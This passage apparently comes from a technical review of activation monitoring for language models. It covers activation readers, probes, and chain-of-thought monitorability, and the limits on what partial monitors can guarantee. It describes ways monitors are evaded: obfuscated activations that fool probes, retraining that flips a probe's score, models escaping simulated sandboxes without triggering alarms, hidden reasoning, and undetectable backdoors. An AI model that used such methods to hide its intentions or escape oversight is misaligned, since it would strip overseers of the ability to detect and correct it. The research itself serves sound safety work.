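Denamganaï treats an NLA as a speaker (the verbalizer) and a listener (the reconstructor) that develop a shared code. Training rewards them for passing activations through text, whatever the words mean to anyone else. If the verbalizer swapped the words "honest" and "deceptive" and the reconstructor swapped them back, every reconstruction would be the same, but a person reading the description would draw the opposite conclusion. Denamganaï proves this in general, so even a perfect reconstruction score can't show that a description means what it appears to mean.

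Zhang and Turner provide a practical example in *how robust are natural language autoencoders*. According to Denamganaï's account, an NLA they trained starting from implausible descriptions reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a standard one. A language model judged only 0.7% of that NLA's claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard NLA, whose figure had fallen from 21% during reinforcement learning.

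To measure what a reader's text is worth to an overseer, Denamganaï used a kind of line-up. A language model wrote a short true account of one aspect of a conversation, then up to eight false versions that each changed one or two claims. Another model, the judge, had to pick the true one from the evidence it was given. Because the accounts' wording can give away the answer, the score subtracts what the judge achieves with evidence from a different conversation:

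*gain = (AUC − AUC with the wrong evidence) / (1 − AUC with the wrong evidence)*

The AUC is the share of false versions that the judge ranks below the true one, with ties counting half. It was 0.615 with descriptions from Qwen 2.5 7B's NLA and 0.563 with the wrong descriptions, a difference of 0.052.

| Evidence the judge read | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation transcript | 99.7% | 100% |
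| NLA description | 12% | 26% |
| Activation oracle's answer | no oracle available | 19% |
| Logit lens, top 30 tokens | at most 7% | at most 7% |

The logit lens in the last row applies the model's final output step directly to an earlier activation, without the J-lens's averaged Jacobian.

Qwen's descriptions conveyed the gist of a conversation well enough to identify which one an activation came from (AUC 0.857), but they conveyed few of the details. The training objective is a more likely reason for this than a private code. A detail that barely changes the activation has little effect on the reconstruction error, however much it matters for oversight, and an FVE of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, a larger share than J-space typically accounts for. Gemma's reconstructor, which had never trained with Qwen's verbalizer, distinguished true from false accounts in Qwen's descriptions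 about as well as Qwen's own reconstructor did, which suggests that the descriptions didn't rely on a private code.

An overseer who has the transcript doesn't need an activation reader to check these facts. Denamganaï therefore also tested whether a hint in a multiple-choice question had caused the model's answer, which the transcript doesn't settle. Denamganaï ran the same question without the hint to see whether the answer changed. A linear probe told the two cases apart with an AUROC of 0.73 for Qwen and 0.87 for Gemma on one set of questions. None of the NLA descriptions at that token, 465 for Qwen and 630 for Gemma, mentioned a hint. No monitor reading them gained more than 8%, and the logit lens and the oracle did no better.

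So an NLA can cover more of an activation's variance than a linear probe and still miss what the probe was built to detect. Kowalski and colleagues found a similar difference in the copying task, where linear probes generally detected concepts much more often than the NLA did. A text reader is more useful for discovering a concern, and a probe is more useful for monitoring it afterwards. The oracle's result is a weaker test of its design, because Denamganaï only prompted it to describe the text and used a layer it wasn't trained on. Both monitored models were small, and the hint test used activations from one token position.

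### Blind spots in retrained oracles

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on a particular model's activations made it worse at reading the concept that the model was hiding. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to play a guessing game in which each version gave clues to a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it. They then trained a separate oracle on each version's activations and asked the oracles to name the words.

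For models trained only on this game, an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B recovered the exact word 94% of the time. The rate was 71% for oracles trained on models with a different secret, and 35% for those trained on a model with the same secret. When a model had two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", the oracle from the "leaf" model gave "moon" a much higher probability than "leaf", and the oracle from the "moon" model did the reverse. The differences were smaller for models trained to refuse to reveal the word, which were harder for all the oracles to read.

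Linear probes on the oracle's own activations could identify the secret word even when the oracle didn't name it, so the information still reached the oracle. Switching off the oracle's training in layers 18 to 23 restored the most access to the word. The oracle probably learns to ignore a concept that is present in every training activation, because the concept doesn't help to distinguish one training answer from another. A persistent hidden aim could be hard to read for the same reason.

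This doesn't necessarily affect every activation reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started an NLA from the weights of the Haiku model with the hidden aim, and the NLA's descriptions revealed the aim. But Bersia and Gaintseva's result gives operators a good reason to keep an oracle trained on an earlier version of the model and compare its answers with the new oracle's.

### Different readers on one task

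Davide and Collovà compared readers on questions that contained a falsehood, such as one asking for the population of "London, capital of France". Minerva answered 29 of 125 such questions wrongly, and Davide and Collovà checked whether each reader found signs that the model still represented the truth.

| Reader | Truth detected (of 29 errors) | False positives (of 20 true-premise prompts) |
|---|---|---|
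| J-lens | 25 | no figure |
| Logit lens | 21 | no figure |
| Linear probe, same layers as the lenses | 14 | 5 |
| Linear probe, best layer | 18 | 4 |

The J-lens did best, but only its lead over the probe in the same layers is statistically significant (p = 0.013). Its leads over the logit lens (p = 0.125) and over the probe at its best layer (p = 0.12) could be due to chance.

The lens scores also depend on the cutoff, which counted a lens as successful if the correct word was among its top ten. In the four cases that only the J-lens caught, the logit lens ranked the word between 17th and 21st, so a cutoff of 25 would have removed the difference. If the word had to rank first, the J-lens would have caught only five cases. Davide and Collovà also knew which word to look for, and an overseer often won't know that.

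The table can't show which reader would make the best monitor because it doesn't include false-positive rates for the lenses. The probe's false-positive rate of 20% to 25% would be far too high for production. The readers also measure different things, since the lenses look for a particular true word and the probe classifies premises as true or false. When the researchers removed the J-lens direction for the false word, Minerva corrected 11 of 25 answers. Removing the probe's direction corrected none, so the probe detected a difference that the model didn't seem to use when answering.

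### Monitors under adversarial pressure

*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2024) showed that adversarial optimisation can defeat several kinds of activation monitor, including linear and nonlinear probes, while the model continues to behave harmfully. The paper also identifies cases where defenders had an advantage.

Jailbreaks not designed to evade a monitor rarely did so. At a false positive rate of 1%, logistic regression and MLP probes both caught at least 90% of attempts for the median type of jailbreak. Probes that used the difference between group averages did worse. Monitors that read every token of the answer did better than those that read only the last token of the prompt. Attackers who could add only ordinary text achieved less obfuscation than those who could change the numbers entering the model, which favours services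 that keep their weights private.

Adding or retraining monitors gave limited protection. Activations that fooled one monitor often fooled others, so several similar monitors don't provide independent checks. When Bailey and colleagues retrained a monitor on its own failures, new failures kept appearing through more than 70 rounds. Libon and colleagues had more success retraining probes during a model's training, but their aim was to change the model, whereas the attacker in Bailey and colleagues' study searched for new inputs to a fixed model.

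Obfuscation was more difficult to achieve without hurting performance when the task was harder. When the monitor looked for signs that a model was writing SQL, a language for querying databases, evading it made the code wrong more often. The researchers also failed to find activations that preserved the model's behaviour while being almost perpendicular to normal ones. A difficult task may leave a model fewer ways to represent the information it needs, which would help monitors detect the behaviours that worry developers most. But writing SQL is only one task, and a harmless one, and a less reliable attack can still succeed if the attacker can try again.

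### Testing again after every change

A monitor's measured performance applies only to the versions of the model and monitor that developers tested. Suppose harmless scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and harmful scores follow the same curve centered on 3. A threshold of 2.33 gives a 1% false positive rate and catches 75% of harmful cases. A model update can shift these scores even if the model isn't hiding anything. If it lowers them all by 0.5, the same threshold catches only 57% of harmful cases. If it raises them all by 0.5, the false positive rate rises to 3.4%.

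A new threshold can correct a uniform shift like this, but a change in what the activations represent may require a new probe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their NLAs seem to transfer well between versions of a model, but they didn't study this carefully.

Changes to the monitor need the same care. A new way of combining information across tokens can raise false alarms on long texts, and retraining an oracle can create a blind spot that doesn't show up in its average score. The new test should therefore include long harmless conversations, attacks adapted to the new monitor, and examples where the hidden concept is known. Developers also need to confirm that the updated model still produces the harmful behaviour in each example meant to show it.

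## What a partial monitor can guarantee

A guarantee rules out a certain kind of failure whenever some assumption holds, whereas a measured detection rate only describes how a monitor did on the cases its developers tried. Monitors with partial coverage can have guarantees too, but these guarantees depend on assumptions that are hard to check in a language model.

### When the monitored part carries everything that matters

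The most useful guarantee would be mediation, which means that the unmonitored part, *u*, affects the behaviour only through the monitored part, *m*. If changing *u* never changes the behaviour while *m* is clamped everywhere the monitor reads it, two runs with the same *m* always produce the same behaviour, so *m* contains everything an operator needs to predict it.

Suppose *m* and *u* can each be 0 or 2, and two models behave as follows.

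| *m* | *u* | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | harmless | harmless |
| 0 | 2 | harmless | harmful |
| 2 | 0 | harmful | harmful |
| 2 | 2 | harmful | harmful |

Model A satisfies the condition, because its behaviour depends only on *m*. Model B doesn't, since *u* alone can trigger harm when *m* is 0. But a researcher who clamped *m* only at 2 would see no effect of *u* in either model. The test has to cover the values of *m* that look harmless, because those are the values at which the monitor would miss harm.

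Under mediation, *u* can still change the reading, but it can affect the behaviour only by changing *m*. The guarantee applies to the information in *m*, not to any particular threshold. If harm occurs whenever *m* is above 1 and the monitor flags only readings above 1.5, a model could lower its reading from 2 to 1.2 and continue the harmful behaviour. The operator could fix this by lowering the threshold to 1, but that wouldn't help with Model B.

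The clamping experiments with the J-lens are approximate tests of this condition. Besides the swaps described earlier, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a test in which the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and asked what it noticed. When they injected only the part of a concept outside J-space, the model seldom reported the concept, even at several times the strength at which it reported the J-space part. When they also clamped the concept's lens coordinates at every layer and position, the model almost never reported it. So J-space carries almost everything that matters for naming a concept.

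Such a test covers only the changes that researchers try. If the behaviour changes only when two unread numbers both exceed 1, raising either one alone would have no effect. Researchers would have to test pairs, and an activation with 5,000 numbers has about 12.5 million of them. The result also applies only to the tasks tested. Mediation clearly fails for some automatic tasks, such as continuing a passage in its own language, so an operator would need to repeat the test on the behaviour that the monitor is meant to catch.

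### How far a score can move

A linear probe's score is *w·h + b*, where *h* is the activation, *w* is the probe's direction and *b* is a constant. If the activation changes by *δ*, the score changes by *w·δ*, and a standard inequality limits how large that can be:

*change in score ≤ ||w|| × ||δ||*

The double bars denote length. The score moves by the full amount only if the change points exactly along or against the probe's direction.

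The direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) has length 1. With *b* = 0, the activation (2.5, 5, 2.5) scores 3.5, which exceeds a threshold of 1.5 by a margin of 2. The change of size 1.5 that lowers the score most is (−0.9, 0, −1.2), which reduces it to 2.0. The monitor therefore still flags the activation after any change of that size. Only a change of size 2 or more could bring the score down to the threshold.

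This holds for any model, whatever caused the activation to change. It also extends to a probe that averages its score over tokens, since the average can't move by more than 1.5 if no token's activation does. It doesn't extend to an attention probe, because a small change in the activations could shift the probe's weight from a high-scoring token to a low-scoring one.

The bound is a worst case. In an activation with 5,000 numbers, a change of size 1.5 in a random direction typically moves the score by only about 0.02, but a model that has learned to steer the score wouldn't change its activations at random.

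It is hard to know how large a change to allow for. Kowalski and colleagues measured how far instructions lowered a reading in the copying task, but other instructions or tasks might lower it by more. The bound also applies only at the layer the probe reads. If the change happens at an earlier layer, the layers in between can amplify it.

Suppose each layer's own contribution changes by at most a tenth of any change in its input. The residual stream carries the original change forward and the layer adds to it, so a change of size 1 grows to at most 1.1 after one layer and 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, after ten. A margin of 2 at layer 30 therefore guarantees detection only if the change at layer 20 is smaller than about 0.77. If each layer could add half of the change in its input, the limit would be about 0.035. Real layers would rarely all amplify a change in the same direction, so the true effect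 is probably much smaller, but a guarantee has to cover the worst case.

Retraining is not subject to such a bound. If we reverse the sign of every weight that writes to the residual stream and every weight that reads from it, including those that turn the final activation into logits, every activation *h* becomes −*h*. The reversed input weights in each layer cancel this change, so the model produces exactly the same text. But the activation (2.5, 5, 2.5) becomes (−2.5, −5, −2.5), a change of size 12.2, and its score goes from 3.5 to −3.5. Ordinary training is very unlikely to make exactly this change, but a penalty for drifting from the original model's outputs would not prevent it.

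### When no linear probe can help

If an operator trains a linear probe on the unmonitored part and finds nothing, the result is reassuring only if a linear probe would have detected whatever was there.

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that no linear probe for a concept can achieve a lower average loss than the best constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if the activations with and without the concept have the same mean. The losses that developers normally use to train probes are convex, which means that the loss for an average of several predictions is never higher than the average of their losses. The paper uses this theorem to build a method for removing a concept from activations while changing them as little as possible.

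If both groups have the same mean, a constant guess does at least as well as any linear probe. Because the loss is convex, a probe's average loss on a group is at least the loss it would have if it gave every member the group's average prediction. Because the probe is linear, that average is its prediction at the group's mean, so it is the same for both groups, and guessing it for every input does at least as well as the probe. If the means differ, making the predictions vary slightly along that difference lowers the usual classification loss.

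The earlier XOR example, in which a behaviour occurs when two numbers have the same sign, satisfies the theorem's condition.

| Activation (*x*, *y*) | Behaviour present? | *x + y* | *x × y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | yes | 2 | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | yes | −2 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | no | 0 | −1 |
| (−1, 1) | no | 0 | −1 |

Both groups have the mean (0, 0). If 1 stands for "present" and 0 for "absent", always predicting 0.5 gives an average squared error of 0.25. Every linear probe that isn't constant does worse. For example, 0.5 + 0.1*x* gives an error of 0.26. A nonlinear probe that multiplies the two numbers separates the groups perfectly.

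"No better than a constant" refers to the loss, not to the number of correct alarms. Flagging every activation with *x + y* above 1 catches one of the two harmful points and neither of the harmless ones. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, similarly note that some linear scores can still be useful for ranking cases, which is what AUROC measures, when the means are equal. But a probe trained to the optimum with the usual logistic loss gives every case the same score when the means are equal, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5 on the data used to equalise them. This follows from the method and isn't evidence about new data, where the means may differ.

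Deceptive and honest answers can also have equal means overall but differ clearly within groups. Suppose 80% of a model's deceptive answers are about code and 20% are ordinary conversation, and the proportions are reversed for honest answers. The average scores along some direction might then be as follows.

| | Code | Conversation | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answers | 5 | 0 | 1 |
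| Deceptive answers | 2 | −3 | 1 |

The overall averages are equal, so no linear probe on this direction alone has a lower loss than a constant. But within each topic, deceptive answers score 3 points lower, so an operator who sorts the answers by topic first can detect the difference.

He and colleagues found this pattern in image models. In one case, they used *LEACE* to remove information from chest X-ray representations about whether the patient had a chest tube. Having a tube was strongly associated with the diagnosis. After the removal, an attacker who ignored the diagnosis did worse than one who guessed from the diagnosis alone, which would normally suggest the removal had worked. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the tube was still detectable. An activation probe that finds nothing in a mixed set of conversations could be failing for the same reason.

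A behaviour that linear probes can't detect at one layer may also become detectable at the next, because the next layer isn't linear. In the XOR example, one neuron could compute *x + y* and another −*x* − *y*, each replacing negative results with zero. Their outputs add up to 2 when the behaviour is present and 0 when it is absent. If the layer writes that sum along a new direction, a linear probe one layer later detects the behaviour every time. A model could also keep information unreadable to linear probes until after the last monitored layer.

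Some evidence suggests that models rely on linearly readable information. Belrose and colleagues fitted an eraser to each layer's input to remove linearly readable information about parts of speech. They started with the first layer and fitted each eraser to activations that the previous ones had already changed. In a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, the loss in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions left it unchanged. We would expect less damage if the model had kept a usable nonlinear copy of this information. But the model was trained without the erasers, and Belrose and colleagues leave open whether training with them would teach a model to encode parts of speech in a completely nonlinear way.

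### What a clean test shows

Suppose a monitor catches all 300 of 300 independent test cases. If its true miss rate were *p*, the probability of that result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. At a miss rate of 1%, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. Any higher miss rate makes the result less likely, so the operator can conclude with about 95% confidence that the miss rate is no more than 1%. In general, *n* cases without a miss bound the rate at roughly 3/*n* at the same confidence level. Showing that a monitor misses fewer than one case in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 such cases.

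The calculation makes no assumption about how the model or the monitor works, but it requires independent cases. If the 300 cases are 30 rewordings of each of ten scenarios, and the monitor either catches all versions of a scenario or misses them all, the test provides only ten independent results. The bound is then about 26%. The bound also fails if developers try several monitors and report the best one. If 20 independent monitors each miss 1% of cases on average, there is a 63% chance that at least one will catch all 300.

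The more serious limit is that the bound applies only to cases like those tested. In most models, the linear probes of Kowalski and colleagues caught nearly every trial with an instruction to think about a concept, but few with an instruction not to. An operator who tested only the first kind could get a clean run of 300. If a tenth of the cases in deployment resembled the second kind and the monitor caught 20% of those, it would miss at least 8% of all cases. (In the copying task there may have been nothing to catch, but the arithmetic is the same for a behaviour that continues.)

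A new model can change the distribution as well. 凤凰网 describes a test in which the UK institute had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a model can access, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, and the institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The figure also reflects both the ability to escape and the ability to avoid detection. Even so, an operator relying on the results from earlier models would have greatly underestimated the risk.

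Even an accurate detection rate doesn't show how likely an alarm is to be true, because that also depends on how common the behaviour is. Suppose one exchange in 10,000 is bad, and the monitor detects 90% of bad exchanges at a false positive rate of 1%. Out of a million exchanges:

| | Bad | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms, or about 0.9%, are true. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.05% without losing any detections would raise this to about 15%. The absence of an alarm lowers the probability that an exchange is bad from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 99,000, but the exchange was already very likely to be harmless. If a single missed case could do great harm, ten misses in a million exchanges may be far too many.

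### When difficult behaviour needs readable steps

A partial monitor might also offer a guarantee when misconduct is difficult to carry out. If a model can't do it without reasoning through it in a readable form, a monitor that reads that form will have something to detect.

Emmons and colleagues made this argument about written reasoning in 2025, claiming that it becomes monitorable when a task requires it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) describes the argument as starting from earlier experiments in which a hint or bias influenced a model's answer without appearing in its chain of thought. The model could have answered in those experiments without writing any reasoning, so the text may have been a justification for an answer it had already reached.

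Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) state the argument mathematically in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Within a pass, information in a standard transformer moves only up the layers, so the model can return a result from its last layer to its first only by writing a token. A calculation with more consecutive steps than one pass allows must therefore go through the text. They call the longest chain of steps between readable points the opaque serial depth.

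To calculate it, they break the network into simple operations on one or two numbers and find the longest chain. Operations that can run side by side count once. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because a circuit can add two pairs at the same time and then add the results. For Gemma 3 27B, the depth is at most

*11,322 + 20 × log₂(number of tokens)*

This comes to 11,662 at the model's maximum text length. Doubling the text length adds only 20 steps, since attention processes all the earlier tokens in parallel.

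This limits how much consecutive reasoning a model can do without writing, but not what it can do within that limit. A chain of 11,662 steps is long, and no one has shown how many steps a particular kind of misconduct takes. Under widely believed conjectures, some planning problems can't be solved at low depth, so the argument is strongest for misconduct that requires long planning. It provides little assurance about behaviour that a model can produce in a single pass.

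Models can also improve within the limit. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) found that depth has grown slowly in open-weight models. It also cites a statement by OpenAI's chief scientist that the company's current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4 in depth. Astra nevertheless solved much harder problems without written steps than the earlier models tested, which suggests that models now use the available depth better. OpenAI similarly found that base models that predict text better can do more reasoning without writing it down, as can models with certain changes to the architecture.

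Other architectures could weaken the guarantee much more. If a model passes a running state from each token to the next, the unread chain can grow with the length of the text. If it feeds its final activations back in as input instead of writing tokens, the chain can be longer still. Brown-Cohen and colleagues find no limit on the chain's length if the model has a permanent memory that no one can read.

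Even when a model must write out its reasoning, the text may leave out what the monitor is meant to detect. Bürger and colleagues distinguish four levels of necessity, each stricter than the one before.

| Level | What the model needs its written reasoning for | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | Monitoring often fails |
| 1 | Reaching the answer | Monitoring can fail |
| 2 | Processing the factor that the monitor is looking for | Monitoring can fail |
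| 3 | Many consecutive steps, mostly about that factor | Probably the level at which Emmons and colleagues found near-perfect monitoring |

In one experiment, researchers gave Qwen3-8B a patient's details and had it choose among ten thyroid conditions. They removed one detail at a time, sampled at least 1,000 chains of thought, and measured how often the model still gave the right diagnosis. If the model is right 50% of the time with the patient's sex and 40% without it, at least a fifth of its right answers must have depended on the patient's sex.

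The analysis included only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of answering correctly without written reasoning. In these cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the right answers, and a query about the hormone thyroxine influenced at least 24%. The chains of thought almost never gave either detail as a reason.

Most of this influence passed through the written reasoning or the activations behind it, but a reader of the text couldn't see it. Bürger and colleagues tested this by taking reasoning that the model had written without the detail, clamping the text and its activations, and adding the detail just before the answer. The effect was only about 7% as large as the full effect for the patient's sex, and 14% for the thyroxine query. This is an example of the limit on mediation: the monitored part may carry the influence in a form that the monitor doesn't recognise.

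These were harmless influences on small models, and a slight bias is easier to leave unstated than a plan. Bürger and colleagues still expect monitoring to work at the highest level, as long as the model hasn't been trained to hide its reasoning and can't control it well. Two results reported by 凤凰网 fit this. The monitor in the sandbox test caught almost all the escapes that required the most complex actions, although it read actions, not reasoning. Models told to leave certain content out of their reasoning had difficulty doing so consistently over tens of thousands of words.

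The argument doesn't carry over directly to activations. It works for text because every long chain of reasoning has to pass through tokens, all of which the monitor can read. Inside a forward pass, a computation doesn't have to pass through the directions that a probe reads. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat everything between two tokens as opaque, so their result gives no guarantee there, however difficult the task is.

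Describing the activations in words doesn't solve this. The text from an NLA isn't part of the monitored model's computation, so the model doesn't need it to reach an answer. A developer could make the text necessary by replacing each activation with the version the NLA rebuilds from its description. But Sheffield and colleagues don't count text as a readable step if developers have strongly optimised it to encode activations, since its words may no longer have their ordinary meaning.

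A weaker version of the argument may still apply to activations, since evading a monitor made a model's SQL code worse. But Gemma 3 27B could represent an unrelated concept while doing hard algebra, so a task's difficulty alone isn't enough to prevent evasion. The argument depends on whether the task needs the representation that the monitor reads, and an operator would have to show that it does with a mediation test for each behaviour.

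### Limits in principle

These guarantees would matter less if a good enough monitor could always tell harmful from harmless processing by examining the whole computation. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* asks whether this is possible even in theory. Its example is an AI system that predicts what cameras will show. The system might predict smiling people because people will be happy or because someone will have tampered with the cameras, so predictions that look the same can arise in different ways.

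The post's closest mathematical parallel is a test for prime numbers. The Fermat test picks a number *a* and checks whether *aⁿ* leaves the same remainder as *a* when divided by *n*. Every prime passes for every choice of *a*, but so do some rare composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting 1 from each of these factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560, or 561 − 1. Someone who sees only that a number passed can't tell whether it is a prime or a Carmichael number.

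In this case, a better test checks the intermediate results of a very similar calculation. With *a* = 2 and *n* = 561, 2²⁸⁰ leaves a remainder of 1, as it could if 561 were prime, but 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67. If 561 were prime, 2¹⁴⁰ would have to leave either 1 or 560. The intermediate value therefore shows that 561 is not prime, even though the final result doesn't. The hope behind activation monitoring is that a model's intermediate values will likewise show differences that its output doesn't.

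But people knew the Fermat test long before they found reliable tests of this kind, and ARC sees no obvious way to derive the better tests from it automatically. A model might likewise learn a process with two very different causes that its developers can't find a way to tell apart. If no efficient method exists, interpretability can't provide one, however well researchers understand the model.

This is an open question. ARC knows of no clear example of two distinct mechanisms that can't be told apart efficiently, but the post's author gives only about a 20% chance that a general theorem is both true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering. If there is no such theorem, one alternative is to protect the sensors well enough that tampering is harder than doing the intended task.

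Cryptography provides firmer limits. Belrose and colleagues point out that activations could, in the worst case, contain a concept in encrypted form that no practical method could decode under standard assumptions. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that, under similar assumptions, someone who controls a model's training can plant a backdoor that efficient testing can't detect, where a backdoor is a behaviour set off by a secret trigger. These results rule out a monitor that works on every possible model, but they don't show that ordinary training produces anything like encryption.
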